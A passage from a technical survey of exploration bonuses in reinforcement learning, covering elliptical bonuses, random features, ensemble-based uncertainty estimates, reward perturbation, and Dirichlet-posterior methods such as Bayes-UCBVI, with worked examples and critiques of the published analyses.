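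1. For each stored visit, it takes the uncertainty before training, s² = φ_oldᵀΛ_old⁻¹φ_old.
2. It computes the new features φ_new of the same visits.
3. It finds the matrix A, with no negative eigenvalues, that minimises Σ(φ_newᵀAφ_new − s²)².
4. It uses A as the inverse of the new starting matrix, and the network's own last-layer weights as the starting estimate of w.

Zahavy and Mannor's printed formula should have s² instead of s. The gradient version from Nabati and colleagues takes one step on A for each visit in a small batch, then removes any negative eigenvalues.

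Each stored visit provides one equation. With 512 features, A has 131,328 free entries, so if the agent has stored fewer visits than that, many different matrices fit equally well but can give different results for states outside the memory.

Refitting can also count the same visit many times, which makes the uncertainty shrink too fast. After refitting Λ, the agent adds the stored visits to it again under their new features, but in the pseudocode of Nabati and colleagues, the refitted matrix already includes those visits. It is safer to refit only the part of Λ that comes from visits no longer in memory.

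Both papers use the matrix for Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws random weights from a Gaussian with covariance proportional to Λ⁻¹ and takes the best action under those weights. Nabati and colleagues note that the method also suits optimistic algorithms. They report results comparable to those of an agent that stores everything, but only on bandit problems. In full reinforcement learning, both the features and the regression targets would change during training.

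### Features that predict the agent's action

A network trained on rewards learns little until the agent finds some, so E3B learns its features from a task that needs no reward. It trains an *inverse dynamics model*, in which a network φ turns each observation into a feature vector and a second network predicts the action aₜ from φ(sₜ) and φ(sₜ₊₁). Both networks are trained to minimise −log p(aₜ | φ(sₜ), φ(sₜ₊₁)). Training does not push φ to encode details that don't help predict the action, such as trees moving outside a window.

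E3B adds β·φᵀΛ⁻¹φ to the reward, where φᵀΛ⁻¹φ is the square of the elliptical bonus. It resets Λ to λI at the start of each episode, and the published algorithm trains φ only after the episode ends. All the vectors in Λ therefore come from the same version of the network, and none go out of date.

With λ = 0.1, the value used in most experiments, a feature vector of length 1 produces a bonus of 10 on its first visit, 0.91 on its second and 0.48 on its third. The bonus is therefore close to a fixed reward for the first visit in each episode. It shrinks as 1/N within an episode but resets at the start of the next, so this decay cannot permanently end exploration. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* reports no significant difference between λ = 0.01, 0.1 and 1. At 0.001, performance fell on one of three measures.

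The reset also erases the record of earlier episodes. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) describes a set of corridors with a reward at the end of only one, and episodes just long enough to walk down one of them. Every corridor earns the same episodic bonus each time, so the agent has no reason to try a different one. On a fixed map with dead ends, the agent scored 0.10 with a bonus that counted visits within the episode and 0.96 with one that counted visits over all of training. In another task with a new map in every episode, the scores were 0.87 and 0.00, respectively. E3B did poorly on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the map never changes, while RND did well.

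The main tests of E3B used 16 tasks from MiniHack, a set of small dungeon games that generate a new level for each episode. Nine tasks were about navigation and seven about using objects. Over 50 million steps and five runs per task, E3B had a significantly higher aggregate score than RND and several newer bonuses. One of these, NovelD, depends on counts within the episode, so unlike E3B it requires a choice of what to count. It failed on nearly all the tasks when it counted whole observations, because they contain a clock. When it counted only the agent's position, it did very well on navigation but failed every object task. When it counted only the game's text messages, the pattern was reversed.

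E3B also matched earlier methods on two sparse-reward versions of *VizDoom*, a 3D shooter. In Habitat, a simulator built from scans of real buildings, it trained without any reward and then explored buildings it had not seen. It revealed significantly more of their area than RND or NovelD did, in three runs per method.

The paper also tested three changes to E3B on MiniHack: a frozen random network for φ, features from the agent's own policy network, and a single matrix for all of training. Each made the results significantly worse. The first two results support the choice of action-predicting features. The third is harder to interpret because a matrix that never resets also mixes feature vectors from every stage of training, so the drop could come from out-of-date features, the long memory, or both.

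E3B's φ had between 256 and 1,024 features. Rank-one updates made the bonus calculation about three times faster than inverting the matrix at every step. Training still took 1.5 to 2 times as long as with the other methods, mainly because the implementation ran an extra pass through φ on the CPU instead of the GPU.

The method can fail when useless actions have distinctive effects. The object tasks originally offered 78 actions, many of them irrelevant. For instance, trying to pay an absent shopkeeper produces a message that there is nobody to pay. The message reveals which action the agent took, so φ is likely to encode it, and the agent can collect bonuses by triggering one message after another. Neither E3B nor any other method tested solved the object tasks until the researchers removed the irrelevant actions. An agent that cycles through many actions without changing its situation probably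 has this problem.

### Fixed random features

RFIG, the method of Radji and Maillard, avoids feature learning altogether. It uses random Fourier features, which are D cosine waves with random directions and offsets:

φᵢ(x) = √(2/D)·cos(ωᵢᵀx + bᵢ)

The agent draws each ωᵢ once from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/ℓ, and each bᵢ uniformly between 0 and 2π. For large D, φ(x)ᵀφ(x′) is close to exp(−‖x−x′‖²/2ℓ²), so the overlap between two states depends only on the distance between them. The overlap is 1 for identical states, 0.61 at distance ℓ and 0.01 at distance 3ℓ. Almost every state looks new if ℓ is too short and familiar if it is too long. Radji and Maillard set ℓ to √d, where d is the effective number of inputs. Two random states with d independent inputs, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, then overlap by about 0.37.

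The bonus is the amount that one more observation would teach the agent about an unknown function. Suppose the function is φᵀw, the weights w start with a standard normal distribution, and each observation has noise of variance λ. After some data, the covariance of w is λΛ⁻¹. The entropy of a Gaussian, which measures how uncertain it is, equals ½ log det of its covariance plus a constant. A new observation at φ changes Λ to Λ + φφᵀ, so the entropy falls by

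½ log det(Λ + φφᵀ) − ½ log det Λ = ½ log(1 + φᵀΛ⁻¹φ)

The result doesn't depend on what the agent observes, so the agent can compute the bonus in advance. Radji and Maillard derive this formula differently, and their final formula for the bonus is right, but one of their intermediate equations is wrong. It gives the variance of the function as φᵀφ − φᵀΛ⁻¹φ. With λ = 1 and no data, Λ is the identity and this variance is zero, which would mean the agent already knew the function exactly. The correct variance is λφᵀΛ⁻¹φ.

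For small x, ½ log(1+x) is close to x/2, so RFIG's bonus is soon close to half the squared elliptical bonus. For a single isolated state with λ = 1, RFIG's bonus is 0.35 before the first visit, 0.048 after nine visits and 0.0050 after 99. The ordinary elliptical bonus with β = 1 would be 1, 0.32 and 0.10 at the same points. Unlike E3B, RFIG never resets its matrix, so Kolter and Ng's warning about bonuses that shrink as 1/N applies to it.

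Radji and Maillard try to slow this decline by adding only a random 6.25% of visits to Λ, or 256 visits per batch of 4,096 steps. On average, this has the same effect as adding φφᵀ/16 for every visit. The decline starts later, but the bonus still shrinks as 1/N. RFIG also normalises its bonus, which cancels much of any constant factor. Sampling adds noise, which affects rare states most. After 16 visits to a state, there is a 36% chance that none of them was added to the matrix. Weighting every visit by 1/16 would avoid that noise.

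The paper's error bound does not cover the algorithm as tested. It limits the gap between RFIG's bonus and the exact information gain, for n observations, to

(ε(λ₀+1)² + ε²λ₀) / (2nλ₀³)

where ε is the largest error in the overlap between any two states. The bound assumes that λ = nλ₀, so λ grows with the data. The experiments fix λ at 1, which means λ₀ = 1/n, and the bound is then about εn²/2. In a run of a million steps, about 62,500 visits enter the matrix. With ε = 0.03, roughly what 1,024 random features might achieve, the bound is about 60 million, for a bonus that starts near 0.35. The actual error may be small, but the theorem says nothing useful about it.

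Making λ grow as the theorem assumes would not help, because the bonus would then barely distinguish rare states from unvisited ones. An unvisited state would have φᵀΛ⁻¹φ = 1/(nλ₀), which falls towards zero as n grows even if the agent never visits that state. A state that takes up a share p of all visits would have 1/(n(p+λ₀)), which is nearly the same when p is much smaller than λ₀. The theorem's error term shrinks as 1/n, but so does the bonus, so the error would not shrink relative to the bonus.

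The features are also not completely fixed, because RFIG scales each input by a running mean and standard deviation that it updates with every batch. When the agent reaches a new region and these values change, a familiar state gets new features, while Λ still contains the old ones. An initial period of random actions reduces the problem, and freezing the scaling after that period would remove it.

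RFIG's results come from the same experiments in which hash counts proved inconsistent, with 32 runs of a million steps per method. With D = 1,024 and λ = 1, RFIG did better than the learning algorithm without a bonus and about as well as RND. It was among the best methods on the half-cheetah robot and a miniature *Breakout*. VIME, which rewards observations that change a learned probabilistic model of the environment, did better on the ant and walker robots but did poorly elsewhere.

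Radji and Maillard rate RFIG's sensitivity to its settings as low and VIME's as high. But they did not vary the settings, and based the ratings only on how results differed between environments. The low rating for RFIG is plausible because it has no network to tune, but ℓ could still matter a great deal.

They leave large images to future work. These will probably be difficult because a moving enemy or a flickering background can change the distance in pixel space as much as a change of room does. Hash codes computed from raw pixels have the same weakness. One solution would be to apply random Fourier features to the output of a trained image network, but the features would again change during training unless that network were frozen.

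### Ensemble disagreements as features

*CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) combines a matrix that resets with features that retain information from earlier episodes. Its agent learns a model of the environment and plans by simulating 15-step sequences in it. Five networks, which start from different random weights, each predict the next state. Let ψ be the vector of all their deviations from the average prediction, divided by √5. The length of ψ measures how much the predictions disagree, and its direction describes how they disagree.

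The reward for a step, conditional information gain (CIG), is

log c + log(1 + ψᵀΛ⁻¹ψ),  Λ = cI + Σ ψψᵀ

where the sum runs over the earlier steps of the same imagined sequence and c is the average squared error of the ensemble's mean prediction. Joseph and colleagues write the reward in terms of a matrix of inner products between steps, but the two forms are algebraically equal. Apart from a constant and the factor ½, this is RFIG's formula with different features and a matrix that starts afresh with each sequence.

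Suppose c = 1 and a step has ‖ψ‖² = 4. If no earlier step has a similar disagreement, the reward is log 5, or 1.61. If the previous step had the same ψ, Λ is 5 in that direction and the reward is log 1.8, or 0.59. A step where the networks agree gets a reward close to 0 even if the agent has not been there in this sequence, whereas E3B would give it a bonus. The agent therefore plans routes through several gaps in its knowledge instead of staying at one. The networks don't train while the agent imagines a sequence, so all the vectors in Λ are consistent.

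Joseph and colleagues sum the covariance of the predictions over the coordinates of the predicted state, which leaves one number for each pair of steps. A simpler derivation would keep the full covariance across steps, but five networks differ from their average in at most four independent ways, so a few steps could then use up all the reward that the sequence can earn. Without the sum, a simulated four-legged robot exploring a maze stopped making progress early in training, while removing the correction for earlier steps only slowed its progress. With the sum, however, CIG no longer gives a formal bound on the information gained.

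CIG had the best aggregate score in a comparison with six other bonuses on 12 tasks without rewards, with five runs each and the same learned world model for all methods. The estimated chance that it beats any given rival on a random task was at least 79%. But in one maze with locked and blocked doors, a bonus for visiting varied states led to about twice as many successes as CIG did.

E3B came last overall. Half of the tasks were small grid puzzles, some with random distractions. In the distracting versions, one action changed the colours on screen at random, and E3B's successes fell to almost zero. The colour change reveals the action, so features that predict actions are likely to encode it, much as they encode MiniHack's messages. The members of an ensemble can learn to predict the same average outcome for the random colours, which makes ψ shrink. CIG and Plan2Explore, which rewards ensemble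 disagreement without the correction for earlier steps, kept finding solutions in all three distracting versions.

The comparison puts E3B at a disadvantage because it was designed for long real episodes, and here its matrix could only draw on imagined sequences of 15 steps. CIG is better suited to short sequences, since its computation grows with the cube of the sequence length. It adds less than 1% to the computation of Plan2Explore at 15 steps, but could require too much computation for episodes of many hundreds of steps. Joseph and colleagues did not test CIG on such episodes or alongside a task reward.

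## Ensembles that stand in for the covariance matrix

A covariance matrix for a million features has 10¹² entries, but the elliptical bonus needs only one number per state, φᵀΛ⁻¹φ. Ash and colleagues' method, anti-concentrated confidence bounds (ACB), estimates this number without storing the matrix. It trains several linear regressors to predict random noise. The noise averages out where the agent has a lot of data, so the predictions are close to zero, but they stay scattered where it has little. The standard deviation of the predictions for a state estimates √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), the square root in the elliptical bonus.

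### Why regression on noise works

Suppose the agent gives each past visit a random target y from a standard normal distribution. It also adds one artificial data point per feature, with feature vector √λ·eᵢ and its own random target, where eᵢ is the one-hot vector for feature i. The sum of φφᵀ over the real and artificial points is exactly Λ, so the least-squares weights are

w = Λ⁻¹ Σ φy

The targets are independent and have variance 1, so

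Cov(w) = Λ⁻¹ (Σ φφᵀ) Λ⁻¹ = Λ⁻¹

The prediction φᵀw therefore has mean 0 and variance φᵀΛ⁻¹φ.

In the first section's example, the agent made nine visits with φ = (1,0), and λ was 1. The first weight is the average of ten random targets, nine from the visits and one from an artificial point, so its variance is 0.1. The second weight is a single random target with variance 1. At φ = (0.6,0.8), these variances give the prediction a standard deviation of 0.822, the same value the matrix gave.

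The artificial points need random targets for the same reason that coin-flip regression needs a random prior. An ordinary ridge penalty instead would give the unvisited direction (0,1) no bonus. Penalising each regressor's distance from its own random starting weights, drawn with variance 1/λ, has the same effect as the artificial points.

### Why ACB takes the maximum

A single regressor gives one draw from this distribution, and that draw can be close to zero by chance. ACB trains M regressors with independent noise and sets the bonus to β·max|φᵀwⱼ|. Each prediction has a 68% chance of being smaller in magnitude than one standard deviation, so the chance that all M are too small is 0.683^M. The table gives an example at (0.6,0.8) with β = 1, where the exact bonus is 0.822.

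| Regressors | Chance that the maximum is at least 0.822 | Median bonus | Middle 90% of bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 0.55 | 0.05 to 1.61 |
| 8 | 95% | 1.43 | 0.83 to 2.24 |
| 32 | over 99.99% | 1.89 | 1.40 to 2.59 |
| 128 | almost certain | 2.29 | 1.87 to 2.91 |

The maximum over M regressors overestimates the exact bonus, but its typical size grows only like √(log M), and by the same factor at every state, so a smaller β can compensate. With 45 regressors, the best action's bonus stays above its exact value throughout a million steps with 95% probability. If β is about twice as large, 18 regressors are enough.

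If the agent only needs to rank states by novelty, the root mean square of the predictions is better than the maximum. With 128 regressors, its relative error is about 6%, while the maximum varies by about 14% of its average.

### What the proofs cover

The derivation assumes the visits are fixed before the agent draws the noise. One version of ACB satisfies this assumption by drawing new noise for the entire history before every choice. Ash and colleagues prove that its regret in a linear bandit is Õ(d√(T log A)) for A actions, with M of order log(T/δ). This matches LinUCB's regret bound except for the factor √(log A), which allows for the chance that any of the A actions has an unusually large bonus.

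Redrawing the noise means refitting every regressor to all the data at each step, which is impractical for a deep agent. The version that needs less computation draws each target once, at the time of the visit, and keeps it. Its regret guarantee of Õ(A√T) covers only bandits with one-hot features. In that case, an action's bonus depends only on how often the agent has tried it and on the noise from those tries, so the proof can treat all the noise as drawn in advance. With overlapping features, old noise influences which actions the agent takes, and those actions determine Λ. Hwang and Oh (2026), in *Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles*, identify this feedback as the main obstacle to analysing noise that persists.

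Ash and colleagues also analyse a compromise for a fixed set of actions. The agent repeats its chosen action before redrawing the noise, and repeats it for longer when the bonus is small. It redraws only about d·log(AT/δ)·log T times, and its regret bound is nearly the same as with constant redrawing.

More is known about *ensemble sampling*, a related method that adds noise to the rewards once and follows a randomly chosen member at each step. *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* (Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári, 2026) proves that the method matches the regret of Thompson sampling, Õ(d^(3/2)√T), with on the order of d·log T members. But the constant is so large that with ten features, 10,000 steps and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires about 244,000 members.

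They also prove that an ensemble with d/2 or fewer members can fail completely. In their example, every vector of length up to 1 is an action, so the agent always moves in the direction of some member's weights. Each update only adds multiples of earlier actions to those weights, so the agent never leaves the subspace spanned by the members' starting weights. If the true weights lie largely outside that subspace, regret grows in proportion to T.

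This result does not apply directly to ACB, but ACB has a similar weakness. If M is smaller than d, all M regressors predict zero in some directions. A given state is unlikely to lie in such a direction if its features don't depend on the noise, so the version with redrawn noise can use far fewer than d regressors.

Hwang and Oh reduce the required ensemble size to order d·log d + d·log log T by redrawing the noise whenever Λ has grown by a set factor in some direction. But drawing the new noise uses the square root of Λ, so their method needs the matrix that ACB is meant to avoid. *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* (2023) acknowledges that ensembles have no clear advantage in linear problems, where Thompson sampling has an exact formula. They become useful when no such formula exists or the matrix is too large.

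### ACB with a deep network

The deep version of ACB gives bonuses to states rather than state-action pairs, and uses gradients as features. For each state, it does the following.

1. It passes the state through a slowly changing copy of the policy network and finds the most probable action.
2. It computes g, the gradient of −log p for that action with respect to all the network's weights.
3. It sets the bonus to max (wⱼᵀg)² over the regressors.
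4. It draws one noise target y per regressor and trains the regressors by gradient descent on (wⱼᵀg − y)² + λ‖wⱼ − wⱼ⁰‖², where wⱼ⁰ are the regressor's starting weights.

Ash and colleagues used 128 regressors, which have 128 million weights when there are a million features. These weights take up about half a gigabyte, compared with 4 terabytes for the matrix. For a last layer with 512 features, the ensemble is only four times smaller than the matrix (65,536 numbers instead of 262,144), and the exact matrix is the better choice. In the games where they compared gradient features with last-layer activations, the agent reached more distinct states with gradients.

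Features still change during training when an ensemble replaces the covariance matrix. Each visit trains the regressors on the features it had at the time, just as it would enter Λ with those features. ACB slows the change by computing gradients on an averaged copy of the policy, whose weights move a millionth of the way towards the current weights at each update. If the copy updates once per batch of 16,384 steps, it moves less than 1% of the way in 100 million steps. The features would then remain close to those of an untrained network.

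The regularisation is strong, with λ = 1,000, and the deep loss includes the penalty at every update, whereas Λ in the linear version contains λI only once. Over n visits, the deep version therefore acts like a penalty of nλ. As a result, the bonus of a familiar state levels off at a value that depends on the state's share of all visits, instead of shrinking to zero. To make the bonus follow visit counts, the penalty on each visit should be λ/n.

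The deep version also squares the predictions, so even with the right penalty its bonus would shrink as 1/N, which can end exploration too early. It has no guarantee on its regret.

Ash and colleagues tested ACB on eight Atari games with five runs each, including three games known to be hard to explore (*Private Eye*, *Pitfall!* and *Gravitar*). They compared it with RND and with ICM, which rewards errors in predicting the next state. When the agents learned from bonuses alone, ACB reached at least as many distinct states as the other methods in most games. When the agents also received the game's rewards, ACB did at least as well as RND in most games. But Ash and colleagues state that ACB does not perform as well as RND on *Montezuma's Revenge*, and *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* reports better results than ACB on several classic exploration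 tasks. ACB is therefore a reasonable alternative to RND, but its link to the elliptical bonus has not produced a clear advantage in games.

### Adding noise to the rewards

Least-squares weights are linear in the targets, so a model trained on rewards plus noise equals the ordinary reward model plus a model trained on the noise alone. An agent that acts greedily on the noisy model explores without a separate bonus.

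*Perturbed-History Exploration in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Kveton, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2019) introduces LinPHE, which needs only one model. Before each choice, LinPHE adds new random *pseudo-rewards*, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, to every past reward and refits the model. These pseudo-rewards have the highest variance possible for numbers between 0 and 1, so their noise is at least as large as the noise in real rewards in that range. If bad luck has made an action look worse than it is, the pseudo-rewards are roughly as likely to make up the difference as the bad luck was to occur.

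Kveton and colleagues prove a regret bound of Õ(d√T) for LinPHE. In tests with 100 actions and up to 20 features, LinPHE had lower regret than LinUCB at every noise level tried. With one pseudo-reward per real reward, it performed about as well as Thompson sampling. The proof, however, requires more than 600 pseudo-rewards per real one with ten features and 10,000 rounds. The efficient implementation still stores a d-by-d matrix, so LinPHE does not solve the storage problem by itself.

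*Randomized Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* (Ishfaq, Cui and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to whole episodes. Its algorithm, LSVI-PHE, works backwards from the last step like LSVI-UCB. At each step it fits M regressions to the usual targets plus fresh Gaussian noise of variance σ², and it uses the highest of the M predictions as the action value. The noise shifts the weights by a Gaussian vector with covariance σ²Λ⁻¹, so σ corresponds to β. A single prediction has a 16% chance of exceeding the noiseless estimate by σ√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) or more, while the highest of M predictions has a 1 − 0.841^M chance.

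In a linear MDP, LSVI-PHE has the same regret bound as LSVI-UCB, but the theorem requires about 300 regressions per step for ten features and δ = 0.05. Another bound covers general function classes. It assumes that the noise makes predictions high enough often enough, which Ishfaq and colleagues verify only for linear functions.

With both methods tuned, LSVI-PHE performed about as well as LSVI-UCB on a 12-state RiverSwim and on *DeepSea*, a grid in which the agent must move right at every step despite a small penalty for doing so. At a fixed noise level, larger ensembles did better on *DeepSea*. A neural version with eight networks was competitive with other deep exploration methods on a car-on-a-hill task with a single reward at the top. This suggests that the theory calls for much larger ensembles than are needed in practice, although the networks were small and the results were averaged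 over just five runs.

If an ensemble isn't optimistic enough, increasing the noise is more efficient than adding members. Janz and colleagues point out that more noise takes no extra computation, while taking the maximum over M members raises the estimate by a factor of √(log M) at best.

### Disagreement among Q-networks

OB2I, the method of Bai and colleagues, builds on Bootstrapped DQN, in which several output heads share one network and each estimates Q-values. The bonus for a state-action pair is the standard deviation of these estimates, so OB2I doesn't train separate noise regressors.

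Bai and colleagues prove that the standard deviation of Q-values under a Bayesian posterior equals √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) if four conditions hold:

- the Q-value is linear in fixed features φ;
- the weights have a Gaussian prior with covariance I/λ;
- the regression targets have Gaussian noise with variance 1;
- the observations are independent.

The result extends to extremely wide networks. The heads' disagreement equals the elliptical bonus only if the heads are also independent draws from the posterior, and only as the number of heads goes to infinity. With ten heads, the estimated standard deviation has a relative error of about 24%.

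OB2I's heads are not such draws, because they all train on the same samples without added noise. They differ mainly in their starting weights and in the target networks that supply their regression targets. How much this can matter is shown in the next table, which gives the standard deviation across a large ensemble of linear models after nine visits to (1,0), with λ = 1 and random starting weights of variance 1. All models train to convergence on the same regression targets, apart from any added noise.

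| Training of the members | (1,0) | (0.6,0.8) | (0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate noise, penalty towards random starting weights | 0.316 | 0.822 | 1 |
| Separate noise, penalty towards zero | 0.300 | 0.180 | 0 |
| No noise, penalty towards random starting weights | 0.100 | 0.802 | 1 |
| No noise, no penalty | 0 | 0.800 | 1 |
| No noise, penalty towards zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the ensemble in the top row reproduces the elliptical bonus. Without noise, members with random starting weights still disagree about unvisited directions, but their disagreement about visited ones shrinks too fast. This disagreement falls as 1/N with a penalty, and without one it disappears after a single visit, as in a fully trained RND. OB2I's heads are closest to the ensemble with no noise and no penalty, although limited training and separate target networks preserve some disagreement.

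Random starting weights do not guarantee that the heads of a deep network disagree enough. Bai and colleagues found that the average bonus started low, rose as the agent explored and then fell. The bonus should have been largest at the start, but the heads were too similar then. The agent therefore also takes random actions early in training, and their frequency gradually falls to zero.

On 49 Atari games, with 20 million frames and five runs per game, OB2I had a median score of 50% of human performance. The same agent without the bonus reached 36%, and OB2I beat it in 36 games. Both agents used an update that passes values backwards through whole episodes. In *Freeway*, the agent scored 32.1 with OB2I's bonus, 22.6 with an RND bonus and 21.5 with neither. OB2I's bonus also scored highest in *Q\*bert* and *Space Invaders*. But Bai and colleagues had used all three games to tune the size of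 their bonus, so the comparison with RND may favor OB2I.

### Signs of a faulty ensemble

An ensemble can fail without any error message, and a bonus that is too low for new states is the most harmful result.

| Fault | Signs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too few members | The ranking of states by bonus changes with the random seed, or when members are added | More members, or the root mean square instead of the maximum |
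| Collapsed members | Predictions nearly coincide, even at states the agent has never visited; the average bonus starts low and rises | Separate noise for each member, and a fixed random function added to its output |
| Undertrained members | More training on the same data changes the bonus; familiar states keep a high bonus, or all states have a low one if the weights started at zero | More gradient steps or a higher learning rate |
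| Penalty too strong | The bonus of a familiar state levels off, and more training does not lower it | A penalty that counts once in total, not at every update |

All four faults are easier to find on a small problem. With a few hundred fixed features, the agent can store Λ and compute √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) exactly. If the ensemble has none of these faults, the root mean square of its predictions should match this value to within about 6% for 128 members, at both visited and unvisited states.

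## Dirichlet posteriors and the Bayesian bootstrap

A Bayesian agent can be optimistic without a bonus formula. It keeps a probability distribution over the possible transition probabilities given its data, computes each action's value under them, and acts on a value near the top of that range. In the tabular case, the distribution is a Dirichlet posterior computed from visit counts. Part of the method carries over to neural networks, because randomly weighting the training data can replace most of the counting.

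### The Dirichlet model

Suppose an action can lead to any of S next states, with unknown probabilities p₁ to p_S. A Dirichlet distribution over these probabilities has one parameter αᵢ for each next state. The agent initially sets these parameters to prior counts, then adds 1 to αᵢ each time the action leads to state i. The updated distribution is exactly the posterior that Bayes' rule gives.

Let α₀ be the sum of the parameters. The average of pᵢ is then mᵢ = αᵢ/α₀. For planning, the agent needs to know how uncertain it is about the expected next-state value, Σ pᵢVᵢ, where Vᵢ is the value of state i. The variance of this sum is

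(Σ mᵢVᵢ² − (Σ mᵢVᵢ)²) / (α₀+1)

The numerator is the variance of the next-state value under the average probabilities, so the standard deviation is small when the next states have similar values. It also falls as 1/√n with the number of visits n. After 100 visits, ignoring the prior, the standard deviation is about 0.50 if half the visits led to a state worth 0 and half to a state worth 10. If the two states are worth 4.9 and 5.1, it is about 0.01.

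### Bayes-UCBVI: a quantile in place of a bonus

Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues (2022), in *From Dirichlet to Rubin*, used this posterior to build an optimistic algorithm, Bayes-UCBVI. Like UCBVI, it plans backwards from the last step of the episode, but it uses a high quantile of the posterior instead of adding a bonus. The κ-quantile is the value that a random draw stays below with probability κ.

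The optimism comes from an imagined state s₀, which gives a reward r₀ above 1 at every step and which the agent never leaves. No real state can have as high a value. Before the first episode, the agent sets its counts as if it had taken every action in every state n₀ times and landed in s₀ each time. The prior gives real states no weight, so the agent doesn't need to know in advance which states exist.

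Before each episode, the agent does the following at each step h, from H back to 1.

1. For each state-action pair, it sets the Dirichlet parameter of s₀ to n₀ and that of every real state to the number of times the pair has led there at step h.
2. It considers random draws of p from this Dirichlet distribution and the expected next-state value Σ pᵢVₕ₊₁(i) that each draw implies.
3. It takes the κ-quantile of these values and adds the reward, which the analysis treats as known: Qₕ(s,a) = rₕ(s,a) + quantile of Σ pᵢVₕ₊₁(i).
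4. It sets Vₕ(s) to the highest Qₕ(s,a) among the available actions.

It then plays the episode greedily and adds the new transitions to its counts. The algorithm needs no separate rule to be optimistic about an action it has never tried, because all of that action's weight is on s₀.

For example, suppose n₀ = 1, the imagined transition is worth 10, and all n real transitions led to states worth 0. The random weight on the imagined transition exceeds x with probability (1−x)ⁿ. Its 90% quantile is therefore 1 − 0.1^(1/n), which gives the action a value of 10(1 − 0.1^(1/n)). This value is 9.0 after one visit, 4.4 after four and 0.56 after 40.

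This value falls roughly as 1/n, the rate at which Kolter and Ng showed that exploration can stop too early. The rate is right here because, if the action led to a state worth 10 with probability x, the agent would miss that state in all n visits with probability (1−x)ⁿ. The quantile is therefore 10 times the largest x for which this probability is at least 10%.

When the real outcomes differ, the quantile falls more slowly. The table shows how far the 90% quantile lies above the average of the real outcomes.

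| Visits | All real outcomes worth 0 | Half worth 0, half worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| 40 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 400 | 0.057 | 0.33 |

With ten times the data, the gap shrinks by a factor of about ten in the middle column and about √10 in the last. The agent gets this result without computing a variance. Shifting weight between outcomes of equal value doesn't change their average, so the posterior is automatically narrow where the possible next states have similar values.

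### Why the quantile is high enough

Bayes-UCBVI has regret Õ(√(H³SAK)) over K episodes once K is at least H³S³A. In terms of the number of steps, T = KH, this is Õ(H√(SAT)). The bound holds for problems whose transition probabilities can differ at every step of the episode, and is optimal for them up to logarithmic factors. UCBVI reaches the same rate only with its variance bonus.

To prove optimism, Tiapkin and colleagues have to show that the quantile is at least μ, the true expected value of the next state. This holds exactly when a draw from the posterior reaches μ with probability at least 1−κ. Most inequalities of this kind are no help, because they limit how often a random quantity strays far from its average. The proof needs the opposite, a guarantee that the posterior strays upwards often enough, which statisticians call anti-concentration. With n̄ = n + n₀, the paper's main technical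 result is

e^(−n̄D) / n̄^(3/2) ≤ P(Σ pᵢVᵢ ≥ μ) ≤ e^(−n̄D)

D measures how far the average probabilities have to move before the expected value reaches μ. The right-hand inequality follows from earlier work, and the left-hand one is new.

Bad luck in the data makes D larger, but with high probability n̄D stays below a logarithmic limit for all pairs at all times. The left-hand inequality then gives a minimum probability that a draw reaches μ, and the algorithm sets 1−κ below that minimum:

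1 − κ = Cδ / (SAH(2n+1)³n̄^(3/2)), with C ≈ 0.0003

The values at step h+1 are optimistic and the quantile covers the sampling error at step h, so the values at step h are optimistic too. Repeating this argument back to the first step completes the proof.

The right-hand inequality keeps the optimism from being excessive. It implies that the quantile exceeds the posterior average by at most

2√(Var·ℓ/n̄) + 2√2·r₀Hℓ/n̄, with ℓ = ln(1/(1−κ))

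where Var is the variance of the next-state value. UCBVI's variance bonus has the same two parts, so the rest of the regret proof can follow UCBVI's.

These settings make the algorithm impossible to run in practice. One lemma requires n₀ to be at least 642, so after 100 real visits the imagined transitions still dominate the posterior. With five states, two actions, ten-step episodes and δ = 0.05, 1−κ is then about 10⁻¹⁸. The quantile has no closed-form expression, and an agent would need far more than 10¹⁸ random draws to estimate it. In their experiments, Tiapkin and colleagues instead used n₀ = 1, κ = 0.85 and 64 draws.

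### From counts to random weights

The posterior can also be described without next-state counts. Each visit gets a random weight, and the weights are drawn together from a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters are all 1. The total weight of the visits that led to a particular next state then has the same distribution as that state's probability under the posterior. A posterior draw of the action's value is therefore a randomly weighted average of the targets y, where each target is a reward plus the value of the next state.

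Statisticians call this procedure the Bayesian bootstrap, which Donald Rubin introduced in 1981. It gives every observation a positive weight, whereas the ordinary bootstrap resamples the data with replacement, so each observation gets a whole-number weight, often zero.

The agent can easily produce Dirichlet weights by drawing a number z for each visit from an exponential distribution with mean 1 and dividing each z by the sum of all the z's. With targets of 10, 0 and 0 and draws of 0.5, 1.2 and 0.8, the weighted average is 5/2.5 = 2.0. With the same targets and draws of 1.5, 0.3 and 0.7, it is 15/2.5 = 6.0.

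A weighted average is also the number x that minimises

Σ z(x − y)²

so each posterior draw is the solution of a weighted regression. A neural network can minimise the same loss with its output Q(s,a) in place of x. If B networks train with separate random weights, their outputs at a state-action pair act as B posterior draws, and the agent can take a quantile of them. The regression itself needs no visit counts. The two remaining ingredients do, because the table version gives every pair its own n₀ imagined transitions and raises κ as n grows.

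To save time, the practical version draws each visit's z once and stores it with the visit. The estimates then share noise across episodes, as in the version of ACB that keeps its random targets. The regret bound assumes the exact quantile, so it doesn't cover the practical version.

### Bootstrapped DQN and its optimistic variant

OB2I builds on Bootstrapped DQN, a multi-headed Q-network that Ian Osband and colleagues introduced in 2016. The network usually has about ten heads, which train on randomly reweighted data. When the agent stores a transition, it draws a 0 or a 1 for each head, and only the heads with a 1 train on that transition. To act, the agent picks a head at random and takes the action with the highest value under that head. An action with an uncertain value gets the highest estimate from some of the heads, so the agent tries it now and then.

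The random masks seem to matter little. Tiapkin and colleagues cite a report that the method works well even when every head trains on every transition. The suggested reason is that gradient training already makes the heads differ enough.

Their own deep algorithm, Bayes-UCBDQN, keeps the heads and changes three things.

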